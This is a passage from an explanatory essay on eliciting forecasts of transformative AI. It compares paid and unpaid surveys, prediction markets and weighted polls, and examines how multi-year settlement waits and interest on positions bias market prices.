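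Other results fall in between. Rholes and Wabitsch report that Peterson and Iyengar found a one-third reduction when they paid for correct answers on politicised subjects such as climate change and firearm sales. The effect of payment evidently depends on the question, so none of these percentages applies directly to AI forecasts.

### Do people bet on the inflation they predict?

A second way to test an unpaid answer is to see whether the same person later risks money on it. Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Inflation Expectations and Behavior*, did this with an online panel of American consumers. In the first survey, in the summer of 2010, 771 people predicted inflation over the next 12 months. More than 30 questions later, they made ten choices between two investments. The first paid less if inflation was higher, for example $350 at 4% inflation and $300 at 5%. The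 second paid a fixed sum, which ranged from $100 to $550 across the ten choices. A year later, two respondents received the proceeds of one of their choices. Most of the panel repeated the exercise after five months.

A person who expects 5% inflation and cares only about average earnings should choose the fixed sum when it is above $300 and the inflation-linked investment when it is below. Someone who expects higher inflation should accept a smaller fixed sum. Respondents followed this pattern on average. Those who took the fixed sum every time, even when it was only $100, had predicted inflation of 9.3% on average in the first survey, which fits because the linked investment is worth less than $100 only if inflation exceeds 9%. People who changed their predictions between the two surveys also tended to change their choices in the right direction and by about the right amount.

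Individual choices matched predictions less closely. Only 32% of respondents in the first survey and 41% in the second switched investments at the point where someone with the same prediction who was indifferent to risk would have switched. Many of the rest had a good reason to switch at a different point. For instance, people who described themselves as cautious with money switched to the fixed sum earlier. But respondents with less education or lower scores on a test of numeracy and financial literacy strayed further, even after Armantier and colleagues allowed for attitudes to risk. So did people who took longer to finish the survey. About one person in ten made choices that no single prediction could explain, and these people also tended to score low on the test. Confusion seems to explain most of these departures better than dishonesty does.

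The experiment can't rule out dishonesty, though. Someone who believes inflation will be 5%, says 8%, and then invests according to their real belief looks the same as an honest person who enjoys risk. Consumers also had little reason to misstate their views about inflation. The findings show that unpaid answers can be a fair guide to what people will do with money, at least when they gain nothing by misstating their views. Their beliefs could still be wrong. In the second survey, the average prediction was 4.8%, and inflation turned out to be 2.9%.

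### Motives for insincere AI forecasts

No study appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers to paid and unpaid forecasts of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Forecasting tournaments don't provide this comparison, because they usually offer every entrant the same chance to win prizes for the best performance. Whether AI researchers would answer differently for money is therefore a matter of judgement, and the answer depends on why they might be insincere.

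Among AI researchers, loyalty to a camp is the closest parallel to partisanship in the political experiments. A researcher known for dismissing AGI as hype may give a late date partly to show which side she is on, and one surrounded by people who expect AGI soon may give an early date for the same reason. Expertise does little to prevent this. In Prior and colleagues' unpaid group, the people who knew most about politics gave the most biased answers, but this pattern disappeared when they had a reason to be accurate. A small payment, or even a polite request, might have a similar effect on AI researchers who answer carelessly or out of habit.

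Payments are less effective against false answers meant as advocacy. Prior and colleagues mention that some people give false answers to influence public opinion. Someone who wants governments to regulate AI might overstate the chance that AGI is near, and someone who fears regulation might understate it. If a survey pays up to $10 under the quadratic scoring rule, a respondent who believes 10% and reports 40% gives up 90 cents on average. A committed campaigner may consider that a small price for influencing public opinion. Advocates who want to prove their sincerity sometimes offer public bets for much larger sums.

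Employers' interests affect forecasts most when the forecaster speaks publicly. A chief executive who says that AGI is three years away may help the company raise billions of dollars, and no survey payment could offset that incentive. An engineer with shares in the same company has much less to gain from lying in an anonymous survey, because one answer among hundreds barely moves the median. She may still repeat the company's line out of habit, in which case having a few dollars at stake might make her think about her answer.

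Reputation also depends on whether other people can see the answer. Armantier and colleagues cite research arguing that professional economic forecasters may misreport their beliefs for reputational reasons. An unknown forecaster may gain more from a bold prediction that comes true than she loses from one that fails, while an established one may prefer to be wrong along with colleagues. A $10 payment is trivial compared with a career, but an anonymous survey doesn't put the forecaster's reputation at stake.

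Some of the remedies Graham and Yair tried don't involve money. People sometimes use a question to express a feeling they can't express elsewhere in the survey. For example, a diner who had good food but terrible service may give the food a low rating. Similarly, a researcher who is frightened of AI might give an early date for AGI to convey her alarm. The organisers could ask separately how worried she is, so that she doesn't need to use the date to tell them.

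Organisers can use a list experiment to survey employees who don't trust a promise of anonymity. They give every respondent a list of statements and ask only how many the respondent agrees with. A randomly chosen half get one extra statement, such as "AGI is more likely than not by 2030". If that half agree with 2.4 statements on average and the other half with 2.0, about 40% of those who saw the extra statement accept it, but nobody has revealed their own view of it. Graham and Yair note that the method gives less precise estimates than their other tests, so it needs many respondents, and few AI companies have enough researchers.

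## Which forecasts better on the same questions, prices or stated probabilities?

Researchers compare markets with stated probabilities by putting the same questions to both and scoring the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The market price is usually more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities, but a weighted average is often at least as accurate as the price.

### What a price averages

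Manski argues that if traders have equal budgets and care only about expected money, a price of p means their average credence lies between p² and 2p − p². At 50 cents, the range is 25% to 75%. At 5 cents, it is 0.25% to 9.75%. Manski considers prices near zero or one very informative because the range is only a few percentage points wide. A narrow range is less reassuring for an unlikely event with huge consequences, since the highest possible average at 5 cents is 39 times the lowest.

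Traders may also learn from the price. Manski shows that if they move their credences towards the price without crossing it, the price stays the same, because each trader still wants the same side of the trade. But their credences are then closer together, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this usually brings their average credence closer to the price.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz used the 2004 US presidential election to check how far a real price might differ from the traders' average credence. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. They looked for distributions of credences that would produce both figures under several attitudes to risk, and the average credence was close to 55% every time. But the check assumes that traders held the same views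 as the public, and prices near 50 cents are the easiest case for a close match, as they acknowledge.

When traders have logarithmic utility, the price weights their beliefs by wealth, which may be an advantage for forecasting. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that if accurate traders grow richer, their beliefs will count for more in the price. The price also comes from the latest trade, so it can change within minutes of news. A plain survey average gives the worst forecaster as much weight as the best, and it may include answers that are months old.

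In a 2004 review that Manski quotes, Wolfers and Zitzewitz went further and wrote that nobody could improve on the price of a truly efficient market by adding polls or other information. Manski replied that efficiency is only a hypothesis that may hold in some markets but not others. Researchers can test it by checking whether combining the price with traders' stated probabilities improves the forecast.

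### Random assignment to markets or polls

In the largest experiment, part of the US intelligence tournament, weighted and recalibrated team polls beat market prices. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that researchers randomly assigned people to a market, a poll they worked on alone, or a poll they worked on in teams of up to 15. The experiment ran for two seasons of ten months each. After each season, the researchers moved the superforecasters out of the experiment, so a few exceptional forecasters can't explain the polls' success.

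Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, put the polls' advantage at 10% to 20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. He gave three reasons for it:

- Some people were consistently better than others, and about 20 settled questions were enough to identify them and give them more weight.
- Accurate forecasters revised their answers often and in small steps, so the researchers could also use the frequency of updates as a sign of skill.
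- People who considered themselves experts on a topic were no more accurate than those who rated themselves modestly.

Atanasov's last point shows a weakness of markets. To decide how much to stake, a trader has to judge how much more she knows than the people betting against her. If traders judge this badly, the largest bets will not always come from those who know the most. Atanasov says he found in later research that traders often misjudged when to bet heavily.

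It is hard to tell how much of the polls' advantage came from asking for probabilities, because forecasters in the winning polls could share information with teammates, and the researchers statistically adjusted the poll forecast before comparing it with a market price. According to *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the polls' lead was biggest at the start of long-running questions.

### Traders who also stated their beliefs

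A second study used the same people for both methods. *Are markets more accurate than polls* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) studied 535 volunteers from the tournament's third year, whom the organisers had randomly assigned to a market. Before placing each order, traders had to state the event's probability on a scale from 0 to 100. The study covers 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election, and about 37,000 completed trades. Because the same people stated probabilities and placed orders at the same moment, neither who took part nor what news they had access to can explain a difference between the two forecasts.

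Traders in this market received a flat payment, as participants did elsewhere in the tournament, so trading well brought them only status. Stating an accurate belief brought no direct reward. The study therefore compares trading with stating probabilities, and it can't show whether cash stakes would have made the prices more accurate.

Traders seem to have taken the unpaid question seriously. Only 16% of orders would lose money on average if the trader's stated belief were correct, as when someone pays $65 for a $100 contract on an event she considers 45% likely. Some of those orders probably came from cautious traders closing a profitable position. Traders who stated more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more.

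Dana and colleagues used a formula to combine the stated beliefs. Its settings came from other forecasters in an earlier year, so they did not tune it to the questions they were testing. The scores below use the scale from 0 to 2.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Mean of the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
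| The same, weighted and extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the 0.210 belief forecast | 0.210 |

Recency made the biggest difference. A question might stay open for months, so a belief from the first week could be badly out of date by the last. Keeping only the newest fifth of the answers closed about 60% of the gap between the plain mean and the price.

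The next step gave more weight to people with a good record. As questions settled, each forecaster received a weight from 0.1 (least accurate) to 1 (most accurate). The formula then raised these weights to the fourth power, so someone with a weight of 0.5 counted one-sixteenth as much as the best forecaster, and someone with 0.1 counted one ten-thousandth as much. After this step, the stated beliefs scored better than the price.

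The last step, extremising, moves the average away from 50%. If the average is p, the new forecast is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The formula turns an average of 60% into 69%, and 70% into 84%. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence should believe about 84%, which is what the formula gives. If Anna and Ben had read the same article, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. Careless answers are another reason to extremise. Someone who believes 95% can overstate it by only 5 points but can understate it by far more, so errors pull the average towards the middle.

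The final belief forecast scored 0.210, against 0.227 for the price (lower is better). If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Dana and colleagues call the difference a 12% reduction, but going from 0.227 to 0.210 is a reduction of about 7%. They compare this small gain to raising the probability given to the correct answer from 66.3% to 67.6%.

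Averaging the price with the belief forecast also gave a score of 0.210, but this improvement on the price was statistically significant because it varied less from question to question than the improvement from the beliefs alone. The combined forecast was more accurate than the price on 85% of the questions.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that nobody can improve on a market price, at least for a play-money market of this size. The traders knew something that the prices failed to capture. But they could see the prices when they stated their beliefs, so the result does not show how well the same people would have done in a survey. Someone with no opinion of her own about Syria could have copied the latest price and adjusted it slightly.

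Prices did relatively better as settlement approached. In the first half of a question's life, the belief forecast scored 0.232 and the price 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, the price was slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. Prices also did worse when there was a large gap, or spread, between the highest price anyone would pay and the lowest anyone would accept. The study's estimates imply that the price was the better forecast during the last three months before settlement if there was no spread, but only during about the last seven weeks if the spread was ten percentage points.

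Dana and colleagues tested whether early prices were less accurate because some informed people had placed orders but found nobody to trade with. Adding the beliefs attached to those unmatched orders made no difference. Most of the stated beliefs' early advantage came from better separating events that would happen from events that would not, and a smaller part came from better calibration. Market organisers can benefit from collecting beliefs even though the cause of this advantage remains unclear. In a simulation, collecting them for only the first 30 days of each question gave about half the improvement from collecting them throughout.

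### Better forecasters and better market designs

When Atanasov and colleagues compared elite and ordinary crowds in the tournament's final year, markets and polls were almost equally accurate. The scores in this table include credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers, so they are lower than ordinary Brier scores for the same forecasts.

| System | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
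|---|---|---|
| Play-money market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, weighted and extremised | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Polls scored slightly better in both columns, but part of their lead came from extremising, which the researchers had not applied to prices. When they extremised the elite market's prices, using a setting that had worked best the year before, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, almost level with the elite poll's.

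Extremising had not helped prices in Dana and colleagues' study, perhaps because the type of market was different. Their traders dealt directly with one another, while the final-year market used an automated market maker, which meant it took a lot of buying to push the price close to 100%. Atanasov and colleagues say that making the price move further with each purchase could also have corrected this problem.

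The type of market also helps explain why polls clearly beat markets in the earlier experiment but not in the later one. The earlier markets were double auctions. In the third season, the researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to a double auction or to a market with an automated market maker. On 147 questions, the automated market was more accurate, scoring 0.211 to the double auction's 0.245. The double auction did worst relative to the automated market on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after a question opened. A thin market for a question about AI would have the same weakness.

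A small number of elite forecasters beat a large ordinary crowd. Atanasov and colleagues averaged the answers of random pairs of elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in each pair. The average score was 0.176, compared with 0.228 for the plain average of more than 300 ordinary forecasters (lower is better). Finding the elite forecasters had taken years, thousands of volunteers and hundreds of settled questions.

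Polls ranked ordinary forecasters more consistently than markets did. The correlation between a forecaster's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. Luck probably matters more in a market, because one large bet can decide a trader's earnings for the year. The very top traders were still good forecasters, and after moving into the elite polls they did about as well as newcomers who had qualified through polls.

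### Does real money make prices more accurate?

All the tournament markets used play money, so their results might understate how well markets can forecast. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money exchange with a play-money one on American football games and found them about equally accurate. Football is a favorable test for play money, since fans enjoy predicting games and have plenty of statistics to study. Each exchange also had its own traders, so the comparison doesn't show how the same people would behave with and without money at stake.

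Play money can work partly because everyone starts with the same amount. In the intelligence tournament, each trader began with $10,000 in play money and could become richer only by trading well. Traders on a real-money exchange can bring wealth they earned or inherited elsewhere. If a price weights beliefs by wealth, play money may give skilled forecasters more influence, but real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information. Which effect is larger probably varies by subject.

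More trading doesn't always help either. Dana and colleagues cite Paul Tetlock's finding that heavier trading in real-money markets could attract naive traders when important news was arriving, which pushed prices further from what the evidence justified. They also describe a study by Goel and colleagues of thousands of American football games, in which betting markets were only slightly more accurate than opinion polls. But football fans constantly see the betting odds, so their opinions may already reflect market prices.

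Scientists have also bet on whether published experiments will replicate, meaning that a new team will get the same result. In these projects, researchers answered a survey and then traded with money from the organisers. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings. The outcomes had a correlation of 0.58 with market prices and 0.56 with average survey answers, so trading for money added very little to the survey. The unweighted survey average may have done well because everyone answered shortly before the market opened and their answers were still current.

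None of these studies randomly assigned people to trade on the same questions with either real or play money. Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American that nobody knew whether strong cash incentives and thousands of traders would have let the markets in the intelligence tournament catch up.

### Real-money markets and professional forecasters

Interest-rate decisions offer a test with more money at stake. They happen often, have clear outcomes and attract both traders and professional forecasters. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Chris Karvetski compared Polymarket's prices with superforecasters' probabilities for 25 meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks. Each forecast divided its probability among a rise, a cut and no change. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, the company that sells these superforecasters' predictions, and was responding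 to a boast by Polymarket's chief executive.

| Method of averaging | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,756 daily forecasts | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| Each meeting counted equally | 0.102 | 0.126 |

Superforecasters did better on 76% of days, but the 1,756 days are not separate tests. A forecaster who leans towards a cut in March will usually score better, or worse, because of it every day until the meeting. There were only 25 meetings, and central banks often respond to the same inflation and recession risks. Superforecasters could also look up Polymarket's prices before answering, so their forecasts may have included much of what traders knew.

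Aaron Brown, in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, treated the same comparison as a series of bets. He calculated that taking the superforecasters' side in every disagreement would have made $477 on 6,393 one-dollar bets, or about 7.5%. He also found that the best combination, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters and 40% on Polymarket, beat either alone. Prices added information to stated probabilities here, just as stated beliefs had added to prices in the tournament. But Brown seems to have chosen the weights after seeing the results, so the same combination might do less well on future decisions.

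In a comparison from outside Good Judgment, Financial Times journalist Joel Suss found that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on Federal Reserve decisions in 2024 and 2025, according to an extract in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Futures traders have far more money at stake than anyone in a play-money tournament. But futures prices have to be converted into probabilities, and investors also use futures to insure against interest rate changes. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* claims that Polymarket simply followed futures prices. If so, beating Polymarket as well is weaker evidence than beating an independent market would be.

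Kalshi did better against ordinary professional surveys. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a study by three economists that Brown summarises, found Kalshi's prices about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey of market professionals and Bloomberg's average of economists' forecasts. Kalshi beat the Bloomberg average on consumer price inflation. It also beat the professionals when the Federal Reserve made a surprisingly large rate cut, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street’s, Study Says* (2026), although a single case is weak evidence. The study had not been peer reviewed when Angelo (2026) reported on it. These results are compatible with Karvetski's, because superforecasters, unlike most survey respondents, are chosen for their past accuracy.

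Markets also did well in the 2024 US elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports average Brier scores for 56 state and district contracts. Polymarket scored 0.040 and Kalshi 0.041, compared with 0.046 for The Economist's model and 0.053 for FiveThirtyEight's. These models calculate probabilities from polls, so the comparison tests traders against statistical models more than against people's stated beliefs. The 56 results were also not independent. Kalshi beat both models in all seven closely contested states, but Donald Trump won all seven, so any forecaster who gave him a slightly higher probability than the models did would have scored better in every one.

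The adjustments researchers make to polls can improve even accurate prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices of political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket were often too close to 50%. An event priced at 70 cents, for example, would tend to happen more than 70% of the time. Brown saw a similar pattern in central-bank forecasts from both Polymarket and the superforecasters, where events given less than a 20% chance almost never happened. A fair comparison would therefore adjust both prices and stated probabilities, or neither. The size of the adjustment varies with the subject, the time left and the size of trades, so a correction that works for elections may not work for AI.

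### Cash, crowds and short horizons

Dana and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of trading, because the same people traded and stated beliefs at the same time. The larger tournament experiment compares whole systems, including teamwork, market design and the formula for combining answers. Karvetski's comparison adds real money but also changes the forecasters. Nobody has yet separated the effect of cash from the effects of trading and selection on one set of questions. The results do support preferring weighted answers from proven forecasters to a plain average, and combining those answers with a price when one is available.

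Nearly all these questions settled within months. The 113 questions in Dana and colleagues' study were open for 102 days on average. Across the tournament, the median question lasted 82 days, and half lasted between 40 and 153 days. Karvetski's daily forecasts work out to about 70 days per central-bank meeting.

In Dana and colleagues' estimates, the advantage of stated beliefs over prices grew by 0.014 in Brier score for each extra month until settlement. This is limited evidence for preferring surveys on transformative AI, because the trend can't continue for anything close to 20 years. By then it would have added 3.36 to the advantage, and the worst possible Brier score is 2. Long waits also distort prices in ways that barely show in a question lasting three months.

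The formula that beat the price in the tournament also needs information that an AI survey may not have. It gives more weight to people who have been right before, and its settings come from hundreds of settled questions. Organisers of a survey on TAI can discard old answers and can borrow weights from short-term questions about AI or from questions about geopolitics, but they can't check whether people who are good at those questions are also good at forecasting TAI.

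## How does a wait of years distort a bet?

A contract on transformative AI may take years to settle. Until then, the platform holds the traders' money, which could have earned a return elsewhere. This opportunity cost stops many people from betting on what they believe and distorts the price that the remaining traders set.

### Beliefs that aren't worth a bet

Suppose a Yes contract costs 48 cents and pays $1 if some AI system passes a test within four years. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere could turn her 48 cents into 58.3 cents in that time, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.2155. She should buy Yes only if she expects it to pay more than that, so her credence must be above about 58%. A No contract costs 52 cents, which would grow to 63.2 cents elsewhere, so No is worth buying only for someone whose credence in the event is below about 37%. Traders with credences between 37% and 58% do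 best not to trade, even though most of them think the price is wrong.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived the general rule for traders who care only about expected money. Let p be the price, q the trader's credence, and b the amount that a dollar invested elsewhere would become by settlement. She buys Yes if q is greater than pb, and No if 1 − q is greater than (1 − p)b. She stays out if

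1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb.

This no-trade range is b − 1 wide at any price. If two people both hand over their stakes at the start, they can find odds that suit them both only if their credences differ by more than b − 1. For a four-year bet when investments return 5% a year, they need to be almost 22 percentage points apart. At the same return, b exceeds 2 after about 14 years, and then even someone certain that AGI will arrive in time and someone certain that it won't could not find odds that suit them both, because both would do better to invest their money.

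Interest on the stakes solves much of this problem. If the platform pays 4% a year, the Yes buyer's 48 cents earns about 8 cents over four years, so she needs to expect only 50 cents from the contract itself. The no-trade range shrinks to roughly 46% to 50%. The table assumes that traders require 5% a year and that interest accumulates on the original stake.

| Wait | Disagreement needed without interest | Disagreement needed with 4% interest |
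|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 points | 1 point |
| 4 years | 22 points | 5 points |
| 10 years | 63 points | 15 points |
| 15 years | No bet possible | 28 points |

Some people require a return of more than 5% a year. If a trader would otherwise buy shares that she expects to return 10% a year, her no-trade range over four years is 29 points wide, even with 4% interest. Someone who expects AI to make share prices rise sharply should require even more. The wait may therefore put off the people most likely to buy Yes.

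Real traders can sell before settlement whenever they find a buyer. Page and Clemen acknowledge that their model, which has only two dates, leaves this out. An AI breakthrough next spring could raise the price and let a Yes holder sell early at a profit. But the buyer also needs a reason to tie up money.

### Why long-dated markets are thin

The no-trade range also explains why few people trade in long-dated markets. Suppose traders' credences are spread evenly from 30% to 70% and the price is 50 cents. If the contract settled tomorrow, nearly all of them would have a reason to trade. With a four-year wait at 5%, more than half of them, those between 39% and 61%, stay out. If one of them learns something that raises her credence from 50% to 57%, she still doesn't buy, so the price doesn't reflect what she has learned.

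Professional traders who offer to both buy and sell have to tie up money too, so they leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices or don't take part. The last trade may then be weeks old, and one large order can move the price a long way. Surveys avoid this problem because answering one ties up no money. Play money reduces it, since nobody can invest it in bonds, but a trader who spends it on a question about 2040 can't use it on one that settles next month.

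Sites for long-term wagers have the same difficulty. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* evaluates Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's real-money site for predictions about topics such as technology and the environment. The essay ranks the available bets after allowing for what a stock market index fund would have earned, and concludes that the site is dysfunctional as a prediction market.

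### Why prices move towards 50%

A long wait also biases the price. *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) traced this to the different amounts of money the two sides put at risk. At a price of 20 cents, Yes costs 20 cents and No costs 80. If the contract is really worth 22 cents, a Yes buyer expects to gain 2 cents on 20, a return of 10%. If it is worth 18 cents, a No buyer expects to gain the same 2 cents on 80, a return of only 2.5%. Over a year, only the first return beats 5%. Traders are therefore quicker to correct a low price when it should be higher than when it should be lower, so unlikely events end up overpriced. At 80 cents the imbalance reverses, and likely events end up underpriced.

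The distortion can be large even when all traders agree on the probability. Suppose they all give an AI milestone a 10% chance of happening within four years, and all require a return of 5% a year. Nobody will pay more than about 8 cents for Yes or 74 cents for No. Since the two contracts cost $1 together, No at 74 cents means Yes at 26. The Yes price can therefore be anywhere from 8 to 26 cents without giving anyone a reason to put in new money. That range runs from 2 points below the shared credence to 16 points above it, so the price is much more likely to be too high than too low. If positions earn 4% interest, the range narrows to about 10 to 14 cents.

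Page and Clemen reached a similar conclusion by considering which traders drop out. When the price is above 50 cents, the no-trade range extends further above the price than below it, so more potential Yes buyers than No buyers usually drop out and the price falls. This holds for many common patterns of belief, including any in which credences cluster symmetrically around one value. In their simulations of 10,000 traders, some of which included risk aversion, the distortion was greatest for prices near zero and $1.

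Page and Clemen also examined more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets that lasted over a month. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near settlement, but earlier prices were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. They calculated that only traders who required relatively low returns could have profited from these errors, which helps explain why nobody corrected them.

### The settlement discount

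The cost of waiting is easiest to see in contracts whose outcome hardly anyone doubts. For months, Polymarket's No contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 traded at around 96 cents. At that price, $1,000 spent on No would earn about 4.2% by settlement, roughly what a safe investment paid. The price implies a 4% chance of his return if read as a probability, but the traders may just have wanted normal interest on their money.

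*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes the price of such a contract as its expected payoff multiplied by a discount factor. The factor is 1 if the contract pays immediately and falls as the wait gets longer. At a required return of 5% a year, it is about 0.95 for a one-year wait, so a contract that is certain to pay $1 trades at 95 cents, a settlement discount of 5 cents.

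The estimate of the factor uses Polymarket contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or above for seven days in a row and did not sharply reverse later. For each length of wait, it relies on the prices closest to $1. The assumption is that traders had the least doubt about these outcomes, so most of the remaining gap below $1 came from the wait.

Gebele and Matthes found that the prices of near-certain contracts fell short of their eventual payoff by an extra 1.7 cents for every 100 days left until settlement, a pattern they call the horizon gradient. Dividing each price by an estimated discount factor removed 48% of the gradient when they estimated the factor from only the very highest prices, which imply a required return of about 3% a year. It removed 88% when they included slightly lower prices, which imply a return of nearly 7%. When they estimated the factor on one set of events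 and applied it to others, the reduction was 56% to 93%.

The bottom of the range seems safer, because lower prices are more likely to reflect real doubt about the outcome, which the method would wrongly count as a cost of waiting. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge this problem. Leaving out contracts that later reversed could also exaggerate the underpricing, since it removes some of the favourites that lost.

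The correction also does little for overall accuracy. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it reduced the calibration error by 20%, but improved the Brier score only from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Most of the remaining error comes from not knowing what will happen, and adjusting for interest doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

The discount formula can't hold for both sides of a contract, because Yes and No together cost $1 but their discounted values add up to less. The more expensive side is discounted, which leaves the cheaper side overpriced, so the price of an unlikely event has to be corrected downward. Suppose a contract on AGI within a year trades at 8 cents. Dividing 8 cents by the discount factor would wrongly raise the estimate. A better method starts with the No contract at 92 cents. At 4.36% a year, the middle of Gebele and Matthes's three estimates, 92 cents today is worth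 about 96 cents in a year, which leaves a 4% chance of AGI. If the contract had two years to run, Yes could trade at 8 cents even if traders considered AGI impossible.

The discount also moves prices when there is no news. If everyone is certain that an event won't happen and requires a return of 5% a year, Yes can trade at 18 cents four years before settlement and at 5 cents one year before. Someone watching the price could easily mistake this fall for growing scepticism about AI, although nobody had changed their mind.

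### How the bias grows with the wait

Nam Anh Le looked for the same bias across all kinds of contracts in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. He summarised it with a calibration slope, which shows how far prices must move to match what happened. Leaving aside any general lean towards Yes or No, a price p with slope s corresponds to a probability of

p^s / (p^s + (1 − p)^s).

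A slope of 1 means the price needs no correction, a slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The extremising formula that improved the tournament's polls is the same formula with a slope of 2.

On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before closing. With a slope of 1.32, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 75%, and 10 cents to about 5%. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, so his figures don't cover the near-certain contracts, where the settlement discount is easiest to see.

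The cost of waiting can explain only part of this rise. A buyer who requires 5% a year would value a 75% chance at 70 cents only if she had to wait about 18 months, but Le's longest category includes every trade made more than a month ahead. The slope in that category also varied widely by subject, from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.73 for politics and 1.74 for sports, although tying up a dollar costs the same in each. In politics, the slope was already 1.34 in the last hour, when almost no wait remained. Le suggests that political traders with strong opposing convictions may keep prices near the middle, but his data can't show whether this is the cause.

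Unlikely events can also be overpriced for reasons unrelated to waiting. Burgi, Deng and Whelan found that modest disagreement among traders, together with a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities, is enough to reproduce the overpricing seen on Kalshi. The bias can also grow as settlement approaches. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey. Prices were well calibrated from about four hours to half an hour before the close, but much too close to 50% in the last ten minutes. In ice hockey, contracts trading at 10 to 40 cents in those minutes almost never paid out.

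Part of this result may arise because the last ten minutes are counted back from the end of the game. If a losing ice hockey team equalises late, the game goes into overtime and the earlier trades no longer fall within those ten minutes. The remaining trades come mostly from games in which the losing team failed to recover, so the prices look worse than they were.

### Interest on positions

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for selected long-running markets. In February 2026 Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket paid 4%. The interest depends on a position's current value. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250, although she put in $500. Unlike a saver, she can also lose her whole stake.

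Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as one would expect if interest reduces the discount. This is weak evidence, because the two platforms also differ in their users, fees and rules. Gebele and Matthes also warn that Polymarket's payments could push prices in markets without rewards further from the true probabilities. A trader who holds both Yes and No in a rewarded market is sure to get $1 back and earns 4% almost without risk, so she may demand a higher return before buying contracts in markets without rewards. This effect isn't yet clear in the data.

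In some markets, Polymarket also lets traders get part of their money back early. Suppose a question asks which of three companies will be first to build some AI system, and exactly one of them must win. Someone who holds one No contract on each of companies A and B will receive $1 if either of them wins and $2 if C wins. A Yes contract on C plus $1 in cash would pay the same, and Polymarket lets her exchange her No contracts for that combination. She then has the $1 immediately and waits for settlement only on the Yes contract.

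The more outcomes a question has, the more money traders can recover this way. Gebele and Matthes found that prices of near-certain outcomes were closer to $1 in markets with six to eight outcomes than in those with three to five. A question about the year AGI will arrive could use the same design.

Antweiler proposed going further by having the market operator invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio. This would help people who would otherwise buy shares, for whom 4% is too little. But a fall in the stock market could then shrink the pool of money that has to pay the winners.

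### A test with simulated traders

Interest on positions is so recent that few long contracts have offered it from start to finish. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Caleb Maresca therefore tested it on simulated traders. Each market had ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2, each with $10,000 and instructions to accept either medium or high risk. The true probability of the event was 5% or 95%. The models were not told which, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash in a safe asset or a risky one.

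Maresca ran markets on an event that was either four days or two years away. Over two years, the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one an expected 20%. In half of the markets, contracts earned interest at the safe rate. Maresca ran each of the four combinations of waiting time and interest 100 times.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
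| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Final gap between best offers to buy and sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait increased the error by 0.72 points, and paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. Interest also brought most of the money back into the market, but the gap between offers to buy and sell remained wide. The result for accuracy depends on how the final price is measured. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell instead of the last trade, the wait added only 0.40 points to the error, which was not statistically significant.

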